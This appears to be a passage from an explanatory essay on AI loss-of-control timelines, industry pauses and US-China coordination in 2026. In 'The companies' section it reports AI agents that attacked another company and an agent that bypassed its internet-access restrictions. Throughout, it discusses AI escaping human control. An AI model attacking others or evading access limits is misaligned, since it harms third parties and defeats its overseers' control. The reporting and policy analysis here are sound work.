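Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act before it is too late, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was describing Congress's last chance, but humanity's could come later, for example if a president acted without Congress or other governments forced a halt.

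The same report gives Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. This estimate is consistent with a one-year deadline if the deadline is conditional, meaning that if AI is going to escape human control, Congress has about a year to prevent it. Nobody can tell in advance whether AI will escape, so the deadline matters even to someone who thinks it probably won't.

Amodei has asked for an extra year or two. That time would help only if people could still use it, so he must think the last-possible point is ahead. He also seems to assume that slowing down can delay that point. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan for a verified slowdown depends on the same assumption.

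Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closer to the first-missed definition. In a post on 22 November, quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits. He thought a good future was possible but would probably require "the whole industry" to depart from the "default path". If "handover" means a permanent loss of control, he was describing the time still left to coordinate. He named no occasion on which the industry had missed its chance, so his post can't be used to date the first-missed point.

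Wang wrote that what people do over the next year will have "great consequence", but he did not call it the last year they can act. Yet Common Dreams reported that he had warned of a technological point of no return, and ETV Bharat wrote in the headline of *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that next year's choices would decide humanity's future. A reader of only those reports would think he had set a deadline. In a follow-up the next day, he stressed that the path "is not inevitable".

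Wang's evidence was mainly about speed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI system Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem that had been open for 167 years. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so AI will probably automate it too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because computers can check much of a proof, while AI research depends on experiments and practical know-how, which Wang himself listed among the remaining gaps. He also runs one of the competing laboratories, and did not say whether Meta was on the default path.

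#### Later dates and doubts

Other forecasters expect this to take much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The definition was demanding because the AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

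If the later dates are right, Hinton's year is much too short. But as in the example of the four summits, a later catastrophe would give governments less extra time than the dates suggest, because chips would keep spreading.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, the current race will not lead to superintelligence, and letting it continue has not been a fatal missed chance. But if another method succeeds, it might need far less computing power, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail in that case.

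### Is coordination still open?

#### The companies

Several companies showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked another company. In September, it announced a broader pause after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Wang said Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and put safety first.

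These pauses are evidence that developers can halt training quickly when they want to, but weak evidence that rivals would stop together, because each company acted alone and planned to resume. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and proposed that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. But he committed Anthropic only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which needs nobody else's agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

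#### Washington

Trump has refused to slow AI down. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI in general.) He called it "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". The same day, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His position may be less fixed than the speech suggests, or he may have had much milder rules in mind than those he opposed in Shenzhen.

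Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's post by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The election makes hearings and bills more likely, but a president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress also can't negotiate a treaty with China by itself.

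#### The United States and China

On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported discussions between the US and China on AI, held alongside trade consultations. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes these as the two countries' first AI dialogue, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would take place by November.

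On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

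EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement, and Bessent told reporters that it had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

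It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. udn reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No public confirmation had emerged by 4 December.

An incident channel and shared testing methods would fit the first stage of MIRI's plan, which focuses on transparency and confidence-building, but they wouldn't limit what anyone may build. The United States has tightened its chip controls, including those on the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI. MIRI's plan also relies on export controls, but mainly against countries outside the agreement, which China would have to join. The new controls may delay Chinese AI while giving China more reason to build a chip industry that outsiders can't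 track.

The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that there is still a chance to coordinate, but nobody is taking it. The two governments have a negotiating channel and regular summits but have not publicly discussed a halt through either.

### Responsibility now

Under the first-missed definition, it is too early to blame anyone for setting humanity on course for catastrophe, because nobody has shown that the default path leads to one, or that the 2023 pause, Anthropic's promise or a stricter accord would have prevented it. People can still be at fault for leaving a serious risk higher than it had to be.

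A common excuse for taking part in the race is that others would run it anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has explained his own participation this way. One company's withdrawal may change little, but that is no reason to reject a joint halt.

Under the last-possible definition, the American and Chinese governments bear the main responsibility, because a halt can't work without them. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither can know whether it will be the last useful meeting, so waiting for a later one is risky.

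Companies can't impose a worldwide halt, but they can avoid shortening the time left to agree on one. Wang says Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than make AI improve itself. Meta could do this without its rivals' agreement.
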